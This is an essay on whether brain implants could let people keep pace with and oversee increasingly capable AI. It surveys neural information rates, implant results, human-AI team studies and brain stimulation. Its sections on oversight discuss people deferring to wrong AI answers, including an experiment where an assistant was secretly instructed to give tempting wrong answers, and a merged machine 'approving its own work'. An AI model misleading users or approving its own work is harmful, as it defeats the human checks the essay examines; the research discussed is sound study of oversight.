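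In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that our thoughts are too rich for our mouth and hands to keep up with. They think people feel this because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, although they will do only one. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

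### What the low figure leaves out

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes a reply by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. According to that summary, this control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

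Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics makes a similar point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that even a crude description of posture, with 14 groups of joints each in one of ten positions and updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits a second. He imagines a fairground game in which a screen shows a cat or a dog and the player throws a basketball into the left or right hoop. Choosing the hoop takes one bit, but aiming, throwing and correcting the throw take far more, and they are what makes the game fun. Angle has a commercial interest in fast implants, but his argument is a fair criticism of anyone who would replace a paralysed person's arm with a voice command.

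It gives much less support to Musk's argument. An implant might carry hundreds of bits a second to a robot body and make the body feel like the player's own, but the player would not decide any faster which hoop to aim at. Of the four tests of control, making choices and overruling the machine both depend on deliberate thought, and Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit appears to hold there.

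A faster stream of plans might still exist in the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so nobody has shown how fast such a stream would be. Jiang doubts it could be many times faster than behaviour. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold over evolution but kept much the same rhythms, perhaps because the muscles they control kept much the same speed. This evidence is suggestive at best. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, and added that nobody really knows why it exists.

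Even a hidden stream ten times as fast would carry only 100 bits a second. The download rate in a typical American home is about 262 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024).

### What implants could do in late 2026

Neuralink said in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its trials. Fortune's September figure of roughly a dozen was evidently out of date, since the company had announced 21 in January. US regulators have now allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, whose results can support a request for approval, and people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant.

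The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The brain has around 100 billion neurons, or about 100 million for each electrode. The device only reads brain activity. Software learns which patterns accompany an attempt to move or speak and turns them into cursor movements or words.

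Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink's best cursor result is 11.32 bits a second. People without disabilities average 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so their rates are hard to compare. Cursor scores are also hard to compare with typing rates, because cursor tests usually treat every target as equally likely, while letters in a sentence are easy to guess.

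Words per minute are easier to compare. Neuralink's participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with each movement assigned to a letter. In October Neuralink announced that a participant in its speech trial had reached 75 words a minute within a week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and about six errors per hundred words. Live in the Future reports that BrainGate, an American academic project, reached 22 words a minute in 2026 with an implant for touch-typing. The table converts these speeds into bits using Zheng and Meister's method for typing, without accounting for errors.

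| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate implant, touch-typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink implant, imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink implant, attempted speech | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Presenter speaking | 160 | 13 |

These are enormous gains for someone who can't move or speak, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly through an implant than they already do. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that Neuralink hopes to reach about 140 words a minute, the pace of conversation, and that Musk promised in October that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" within a few years. An implant might well beat the fastest typist at copying a page, but a person composing their own sentences would still have to think of them.

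The implants are also becoming easier to use, which may matter more to participants than another bit per second. They used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their implants because the recorded signals drift. Neuralink cut this to about ten minutes a week for some of them by training software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings.

A fast connection also seems unnecessary for a person and a machine to feel like one. Tesla Mag relays Neuralink's account that participants at first try to move a hand, but after a few minutes they stop thinking about the movement and the cursor goes where they want. Their connection is about as fast as an ordinary mouse.

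Paradromics reports a much higher rate in sheep, over 200 bits a second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rate in trials by BrainGate or Neuralink, and 100 to 200 times that of Synchron, another American rival. *SONIC* describes how researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of tones, recorded from the part of the cortex that handles sound, and used software to work out which tones the animals had heard. This is a good test of the hardware, but it isn't evidence of how fast anyone can express a thought, because the sheep were listening to sounds rather than trying to communicate.

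Jiang distinguishes three meanings of bandwidth: how much activity a device records, how much of that activity software can interpret, and how much the person means to express. Paradromics raised the amount that software can interpret. More electrodes will probably raise it further and will make decoding more accurate, but they won't give people more to express.

Other designs differ mainly in how they reach the brain. In November Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of living neurons. Surgeons would lay the cells on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that two of the inventors left to found a competitor, Science Corporation. In China, a brain chip has entered the health insurance system, according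 to Chip.pl. This suggests that China may be ahead in getting implants to ordinary patients, which is a separate matter from their speed.

Subsense and Merge Labs, which hope to avoid surgery, have further to go. A crude sensor would not be enough, even if people have only ten bits a second to send. Angle gives the example of a speed camera. A number plate takes only a few dozen bits to transmit, but a camera with eight pixels could not read it.

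Writing to the brain is harder to compare, because most devices that do it treat disease. Some stimulators interrupt epileptic seizures or ease Parkinson's disease, and researchers have used electrodes in the brain to give people a sense of touch from a robotic arm. Neuralink's Blindsight, which is meant to give blind people some vision, was waiting for regulators in January, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*.

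None of these devices adds knowledge or reasoning to a healthy mind. Jiang argues that nobody will be able to upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pianist's brain activity is fitted to that pianist's hands. Jiang leaves open whether facts could ever be written into a brain. The nearest thing to added intelligence is a feature Neuralink is testing that lets a participant start an agent run by Grok, Musk's AI, by thinking "Hey Neuralink", though the intelligence is still in the agent. This is very useful for someone who can't speak, but everyone else can start an agent by talking to it.

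### What a perfect connection would save

Suppose that someone eventually builds an instant connection. It would remove the time people spend getting thoughts into and out of a machine, but not the time they spend having them. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl devised to show how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer, gives a way to estimate the gain. If a person accounts for a share *p* of the time a task takes, the machine accounts for a share *m*, and the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes

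1 / (*p* + *m*/*s*)

times faster.

In a hypothetical 100-minute task, the machine works for 90 minutes and the person for 10. The person spends four of those ten minutes typing, clicking and waiting for the screen, and the other six thinking.

| | Person | Machine | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 min | 90 min | 100 min | 1 |
| Machine 1,000 times faster | 10 min | 5.4 s | 10 min 5 s | 9.9 |
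| The same, with an instant connection | 6 min | 5.4 s | 6 min 5 s | 16.4 |

The connection lets the pair do about two-thirds more work in the same time, and most firms would pay for that. But even an infinitely fast machine could not raise the speed-up above 16.7 while the person still needed six minutes to think. A machine that also did the person's share, at its own speed, would finish in six seconds, about sixty times faster than the person with the perfect implant, so the connection would hardly reduce the pressure to remove the person.

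An instant connection would help even less for someone who approves every step. An approval is a single bit that a click already sends quickly, and most of the time is spent understanding the proposal. If an agent proposes 200 steps a day, and each takes 30 seconds to understand and half a second to approve, the work takes about an hour and 42 minutes. Instant approval would save 100 seconds. If the agent became a thousand times faster and proposed 200,000 steps a day, checking one day's proposals would take more than two months without a break.

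A connection would help far more if it made people understand faster. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* assumes that whatever makes consent valid has to happen in the person's brain, which can exchange information with a machine only as fast as it can process it. On that assumption, a connection can't speed up the understanding that consent requires. The paper instead proposes adding laboratory-grown brain tissue, at some risk to the person's identity. Kurzweil would reject the assumption because he counts the machine part as the person, so a machine part that understood the proposal could consent to it. But then the machine would be approving its own work, which the checking was supposed to prevent.

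Someone who only sets goals has much less to transmit. Picking one goal out of a million takes 20 bits, or about two seconds at ten bits a second. Working out which one they want may take much longer, but an implant wouldn't shorten that. Jiang points out that people who share a language, a history and a situation can convey a great deal in a short sentence. An AI that knew its user well could also act on a few words, so improving the AI's understanding of its user may help more than a faster connection.

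If a person spends six minutes describing a project that keeps a machine busy for 30 days, an instant connection could save at most six minutes in a month. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in 43 minutes, and the six minutes would start to matter. The person could respond by setting larger goals that each take the faster machine a month. They would then keep up easily, but each goal would cover a thousand times as much unchecked work. Stopping the machine would still take only one bit, but the person would need to know when to send it.

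## Whether people still contribute, and still decide, when the machine is better

To know when to stop a machine, a person has to be able to judge its work. People already try to do this in human-AI teams, where they have to decide when to trust an AI that may be better at the job than they are. These teams are the closest thing yet to a test of merging humans with machines.

A person working with a machine may solve the problem, check the machine's solution or choose the aim. A lawyer might draft a contract for the sale of a house, check one that an AI drafted, or advise the client not to sell. AI could make lawyers unnecessary for drafting long before it made them unnecessary for checking, and neither change would determine who decides whether to sell.

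### Chess

Since the 1990s, chess players have been working with machines that can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

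In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Human-computer pairs beat both unaided grandmasters and unaided programs. By Kasparov's account, even Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a laptop. Grandmasters with computers also entered, but the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov thought they won because they were good at coaching their machines to look deeply into a position. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters, so they contributed mostly skill at directing and checking the programs.

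Pairs still had an edge in a 2014 freestyle event, winning 53 games to 42 for programs playing alone, by the writer Kevin Kelly's count. But the programs kept improving, and a person who overrode one became more likely to spoil a move than to improve it. In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use any program, and almost every game at the top level now ends in a draw. This may partly be because chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, which leaves the human with nothing to improve.

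The cyborg period in chess, when a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, lasted about twenty years. By its end, people were no longer useful for finding moves or, later, for checking the computer's. The rules of chess fix the aim of the game, so chess provides no evidence about who would choose the aim where no rules set it. Although a chess program on a phone can now beat any human player, people still decide whether to play and against whom.

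### Experiments with older AI

Most work gives people less practice and feedback than chess does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The gap between the teams and the better partner was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). That is a small effect, but it means that, judged on performance alone, one partner should usually have been left out.

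The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One of the pooled studies included three tasks with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants, and two of them show the pattern well.

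| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People evidently knew when to trust themselves in the bird task, but in the hotel-review task they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at recognising its mistakes. This hypothesis fits the data, and if it is right, people will find it hard to supervise a superintelligence. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so people could nearly always overrule the AI, but they tended to use that power badly when the AI was better at the task.

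The kind of task affected the results, but telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no reliable difference. Teams showed a loss in performance when choosing between fixed options and seemed to show a small gain when creating something, such as a text or an image, though there were too few creative experiments to rule out no gain at all. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, so this approach, which might suit them best, had hardly been tested.

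The AI in these experiments is now several generations old, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. More teams now resemble the judges of hotel reviews than the judges of birds, unless people have become better at knowing when to defer.

### Following a wrong answer

People can also defer too much. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They measured how often people do this in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, using puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

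Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants typed their own answers and were free to ignore the assistant.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had the assistant consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Many such puzzles are easy to check. Anyone told that the ball costs ten cents can work out that the bat must cost $1.10, for a total of $1.20. A right to refuse is most useful when a proposal is this easy to check, but people mostly didn't use it. Although they had formal authority over their answers, the assistant usually had the real authority on the puzzles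 where they asked for help.

The assistant also made people more confident in their answers, even though about half of its own answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

Overall, people with the assistant got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. The assistant would have scored about 51 per cent by itself. If people had recognised all of its wrong answers and attempted those puzzles themselves, they would have scored about 73 per cent, so they got roughly a fifth of the possible improvement.

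Shaw and Nave then tried to reduce the effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for participants without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

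| Share of puzzles people got right | Without the assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Among people given pay and feedback, those whose assistant was wrong did much worse than those who had no assistant. They did about as well as unpaid people working alone, so the faulty assistant cancelled nearly all the benefit of the pay and feedback. The experiment always combined the two, so it can't separate their effects. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

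The experiments exaggerate how much harm ordinary users suffer, because participants had no reason to expect planted errors. ChatGPT usually gets simple puzzles right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. But the experiments do imitate the rare occasions when the machine is wrong, which are the only times a merged person's veto matters. Immediate feedback is also hard to arrange outside a laboratory. With a superintelligence, it would have to come from someone who could already tell whether the answer was right, and who would have little need for another person to check it.

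Deferring to a machine may also make people worse at checking its work later. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors who regularly used AI during endoscopy, an examination with a camera inside the body, became worse at diagnosis without AI.

### Writing code and training new models

Software companies have moved furthest from having people solve problems to having them check the machine's solutions. In April 2026, AI was writing 75 per cent of new code at Google and human developers were reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share had been 25 per cent in October 2024.

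Although AI agents write code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, people still had a hand in about 88 per cent of proposed code changes in September, and a person reviewed every change before release. Agents handled the other 11.9 per cent entirely by themselves, up from 7.5 per cent in April. These figures come from the laboratory's safety report for its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as detailed in the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

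The 88 per cent is good evidence that people are still involved, but weaker evidence that they are needed, because it counts a change that an engineer half rewrote the same as one that an engineer only slightly adjusted. The share is also falling, though nobody can say how fast it will continue to fall. If agents take over another 4.4 percentage points every five months, they will handle every change in a little more than eight years. If their share instead keeps growing by the same proportion, they will do so in slightly under two.

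OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI concludes that people are "still central" to AI development. But its heaviest users now each use about $23,000 of AI a day at list prices, and they are unlikely to read most of what it produces.

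People's contribution looks larger when the job is to invent something. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, which had never seen the method, spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the improvement the human method had produced. The test is demanding and realistic, but it compares the agents with only one human invention, and presumably a good one.

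Companies disagree about how much all this speeds up their research. DeepMind's index of 92 tests has risen about 30 per cent faster since April than before, but the difference is not significant and could be chance. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate and attributed most of the gain to AI, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two findings are closer than they sound, because the low end of METR's range, 1.3 to 3 times, matches DeepMind's 30 per cent. Neither finding implies that people have stopped contributing, and research that goes twice as fast while people still steer it is roughly what one would expect in a productive cyborg period.

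### Proofs whose main ideas came from AI

In mathematics, the share of problem-solving done by people has fallen much further. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, but could help an expert who was stuck. He called this a "sweet spot" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In October 2026, OpenAI released a batch of mathematics manuscripts that AI had written by itself, according to the blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*. The post suggests that they were harder to read, and therefore harder to check, than an AI-written proof that a person had edited.

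By early 2026, AI had solved a problem that specialists had not. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three colleagues were stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold the nucleus of an atom together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that a public version of ChatGPT proposed the answer and a more powerful internal model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing it up. "Maybe we'd have never gotten it," Strominger said, but he added that they might have found a trick the next day.

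So the humans took much longer to check the solution than the machine took to find it. Google DeepMind expects this to become common. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts how to validate AI-generated ideas first among the questions that agents raise for science.

Machines can take over some of the checking too. A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson had helped pose 18 years earlier. Aaronson accepted the proof without fully understanding it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. He did so partly because software had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and partly because other leading researchers had worked through it and could explain it. Someone still has to check that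 the Lean statement matches the conjecture, but that is a far smaller job than following the proof.

Few subjects have a proof checker like Lean. The startup's chief executive points out that physicists have to test their calculations by experiment. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Software can check a proof about a voting system, but not whether people will be glad they adopted it. People will probably keep the job of checking longest where no quick test exists, and unfortunately those are also the cases in which they are most likely to accept the machine's answer without checking it.

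### Choosing what to work on

People chose the problem in these cases, even when they contributed little to the solution. Strominger picked one that several physicists had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. DeepMind reports that people are still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong.

A larger study gave AI more of this choice. Times Higher Education reports in *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* that researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere set 936 agents to work for 12 weeks. People picked broad themes, mostly in AI research, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. The study found a genuinely new method,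 concept or problem in 89 per cent of the human papers and 20 per cent of the agents'. Without human direction, the agents tended to produce small variations on existing tests.

The researchers conclude that original questions still depend on people. That is a reasonable reading of the figures, but AI models supplied at least some of the ratings, and a model may not be a good judge of what matters. Finding a promising question is also a skill, and better models may well learn it, as they learned to prove theorems.

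People could keep the right to choose the aims even if AI became better at suggesting them, just as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon. We can't learn from this evidence whether they would. The rules of chess set the aim, psychologists set it in the laboratory, and companies set it for their coding agents. Nobody ran a trial in which the person and the machine had different aims and then recorded whose aim the work served.

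However, the machine's abilities already affect what people choose. The particle physicist Nathaniel Craig, on a visiting position at OpenAI, recently tackled a fifty-year-old difficulty in putting part of the standard theory of particles on a sound mathematical footing. *AI and Chiral Fermions* notes that Craig seems never to have written about that field before. Craig proposed a strategy and refined it over several rounds with outside experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which then led the proof. Craig and colleagues proposed tests of the result, which Astra carried out.

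Unlike Licklider, who had let clerical work limit his choice of problems, Craig could choose one outside his expertise because the machine supplied what he lacked. He still made the choice himself, but he had to rely on the machine for much of the mathematics and was less able than usual to notice if it was wrong.

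## Whose will it is when a device acts on the brain

A device that writes to the brain could change a person's wishes directly, whereas the AI that helped Nathaniel Craig could influence what he wanted only through what he read, as a book or a colleague might.

An implant that only reads brain activity can also go wrong. If it types "no" for someone who wants to write "yes", the person still wants "yes", sees the mistake and objects. But if an implant stimulates the brain so that the person wants to write "no", the word on the screen matches that wish, and the person has no reason to object.

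Consent raises the same problem. Someone who agrees to an implant in March does so with the wishes they have then. If the implant changes those wishes, their approval in June is partly an effect of the implant, so asking whether they are content no longer settles who is in charge. People can sensibly choose to have their wishes changed, as patients do when they take a drug to stop craving alcohol. The original consent therefore still counts for something, but it covers only the changes the person foresaw.

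### Rats that work for pleasure

Experiments on rats demonstrate this most clearly. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002) showed that an experimenter could guide a freely moving rat much like a robot. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the team fitted five rats with brain electrodes and backpacks of electronics. Some electrodes stimulated the regions that process touch from the left and right whiskers, and another stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in pleasure.

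As a rat came to a turning in the maze, the experimenter stimulated one of the whisker regions to imitate a touch on one side. If the rat turned that way, it got a pulse of reward. The rats learned this in five or ten minutes, and after a week's training they turned on cue even without the reward, according to Innovations Report's *Here come the Ratbots*.

The experimenters could then steer the rats from a laptop up to 500 metres away. The rats climbed steps and a tree, hopped off ledges and crossed heaps of broken concrete. They also crossed brightly lit open spaces, which they would instinctively avoid, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control*. "They work for pleasure," said Sanjiv Talwar, who led the research.

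The reward outweighed a rat's fear of open spaces, but even continuous stimulation could not make the animal jump from a dangerous height. Talwar said that without their backpacks the animals were like any other rats. Robin Murphy, who develops search-and-rescue robots, questioned whether the rewards would keep a rat on task among the distractions of a real disaster.

Recent work on insects interferes with the animal less. The University of Osaka's *Light-Driven Cockroach Cyborgs Navigate Without Wires or Surgery* (2025) describes cockroaches that researchers guided with light. On average, 81.3 per cent of the insects' movements were natural, and the rest needed stimulation. The guided cockroaches usually escaped from complex surroundings in which unguided ones often got stuck. Electrical stimulation became less effective as the trials went on, but light kept working.

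University of Osaka's *AI listens to insect body signals to guide cyborg cockroaches* (2026) describes a newer system in which an AI estimates a cockroach's state from its heartbeat, nerve signals and movement, then decides whether to stimulate it. Diena.lt's *Mokslininkai peržengė naują ribą*, a Lithuanian news report apparently about the same system, adds that ultraviolet light made the insects change direction and vibration made them move forward. The AI drove cockroaches past tempting food in a maze, and some of them completed the route, while ordinary cockroaches mostly stopped at the food. The best model recognised an insect's state with up to 93 per cent accuracy on recordings from 20 insects, but accuracy fell to 65 per cent in real time, when the AI was using the result to decide whether to intervene.

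The cockroach presumably still wants the food as the light drives it past. A person in that position would know that something was forcing them, and could complain. The rat has nothing to complain about, because the stimulation makes it prefer the experimenter's route. Steering by reward is the hard case because observers usually decide who is in charge by what happens when the two parties disagree, and the rat and the experimenter don't disagree.

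Employers also steer people with rewards, but an employee can judge whether what a wage buys is worth the work. A pulse to the reward pathway gives the rat nothing it can use and simply makes it keener on whatever it has just done. In Byrnes's terms, Talwar's team had taken over part of the steering subsystem's job. They didn't need to know how to climb rubble, because the rat did. If an AI controlled such an electrode in a person, the AI would hold the position that Musk's argument reserves for the human.

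### Urges from an electrode

Experimenters have produced much smaller effects in people, but people can describe them. In 2009 the neuroscientist Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although recordings detected no activity in their muscles. Stimulating the premotor region, farther forward, did make their mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

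Discover Magazine quotes a 76-year-old man who felt "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth", and a 42-year-old who exclaimed that his hand had moved when it had not. Desmurget suggested that the stronger current reached brain areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold. Feedback from the body would normally correct the simulation.

Stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, a frontal area, is also linked with an urge to move, according to *The Psychologist*. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements* (2018), Desmurget, Richard and colleagues reported that stimulating another part of the parietal cortex blocked hand movements that patients were trying to make.

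A desire to roll one's tongue is very different from a desire to trust an AI, and we should be careful about generalising from seven people undergoing brain surgery. The older man also felt the urge without acting on it, so he kept some power to refuse. But the experiment shows that stimulation can produce a sincere report of what someone wanted or did, so a merged person's own word on these things would be weaker evidence than an unmerged person's.

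### Patients who feel unlike themselves

Deep brain stimulation has longer-lasting effects. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses deep in the brain, most often to relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. More than 100,000 people had received the treatment by 2013.

For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australian patients with Parkinson's disease for about 45 minutes each. Thirteen felt that the disease had intruded on their lives, and eight of those reported feeling estranged from themselves after surgery, at least at times. The reports of the other five were too unclear to classify. None of the four patients who were at ease with their disease felt estranged.

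One woman developed mania and became so impulsive that her children told her they didn't recognise her. Another felt so strong that she tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. A third, whose stimulation had gone up that day, set out on foot to reach her husband, a journey that would have taken days. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she said. There was nothing she could do about it, but she knew the cause, so she knew someone could fix it.

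She could still tell her own wishes from those that came with the stimulation. Musk hopes to remove this distinction by making the machine feel like part of the person. Some of the patients already talked about their stimulators that way. "I charged myself up this morning," said a man who had also felt he had lost his true self. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that regarding the device as part of oneself does not reliably protect against estrangement.

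Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) followed 49 patients. Each patient named the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness, humour or independence. The patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery, and again six and twelve months after. At six months, 23 patients rated themselves clearly higher on at least one characteristic, and four rated themselves clearly lower. The care partners' ratings were similar, with 21 patients higher and four lower.

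This is far better evidence of frequency than the interviews, because the researchers recruited nearly every eligible patient at one clinic and took ratings in advance. But the ratings covered only what people were afraid of losing. They might not have captured something a patient gained, such as the confidence that led to the pool table.

Patients can also miss a change in themselves. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study in which Pham and colleagues assessed 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after it. Close relatives noticed that the patients had become less inclined to think before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. This finding supports Merner and colleagues' decision to ask the spouses.

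The dispute has gone on for years with rather little data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 publications from a decade, of which 65 were reviews or opinion, ten were interview studies, and only two contained quantitative data. Gilbert himself has questioned how well the evidence supports claims that stimulation changes personality. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, subtitled "Deflating, but not Bursting, the Bubble". A clinical review, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, considers personality changes "not the norm" and typically mild and temporary.

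Some patients aren't troubled at all. One participant in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

Most patients, then, seem to keep the character they valued or recover some of it, and a minority change in ways that nobody intended. Engineers designed these stimulators to treat movement, so any effect on what patients want is a side effect. The rate of such side effects is weak evidence of what a device could do if somebody designed it to change people's wishes.

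### Feeling in control

People usually know that an action is theirs through a sense of agency, the feeling of causing it. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) tested how reliable this feeling is in a man with a severe spinal injury who had been using a brain implant for two years. The implant's 96 electrodes recorded activity in his motor cortex. Software worked out which of four hand movements he intended, and electrodes on his forearm then stimulated the muscles to make that movement.

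In half of the trials, the researchers made the system produce the opposite movement, such as closing the hand when he was trying to open it. After each of 844 trials, he said whether he felt in control.

| Feedback he received | Felt in control |
|---|---|
| Saw a virtual hand make the right movement | 93.8% |
| Saw it make the opposite movement | 5.2% |
| Felt his hidden hand make the right movement | 97.5% |
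| Felt it make the opposite movement | 8.8% |
| Felt the right movement but saw the opposite one | 68.9% |
| Saw the right movement but felt the opposite one | 52.2% |

His sense of agency was a good guide when he had one kind of feedback at a time, but a much worse one when the two kinds conflicted. When his real hand did the opposite of what he intended, a picture of the right movement still made him feel in control about half the time. He relied more on feeling than on sight, whereas sight had more influence in an earlier experiment without an implant, *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. People may differ, or the balance may depend on how the machine is connected.

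The recordings from his brain are more troubling, because they show that the system's own action partly overwrote the signal it was supposed to follow. Before the hand moved, activity in the motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. After the stimulation moved his muscles, the activity reflected the movement they had made, even if it was the wrong one. The software then assigned less confidence to his real intention and a higher score to the opposite movement. These results come from one highly practised man, and Serino and colleagues warn that some may be peculiar to him.

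The feeling of control also seems to depend on what the brain is doing before a movement. In healthy volunteers, certain brain rhythms before a movement correlated with how much control people reported (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*).

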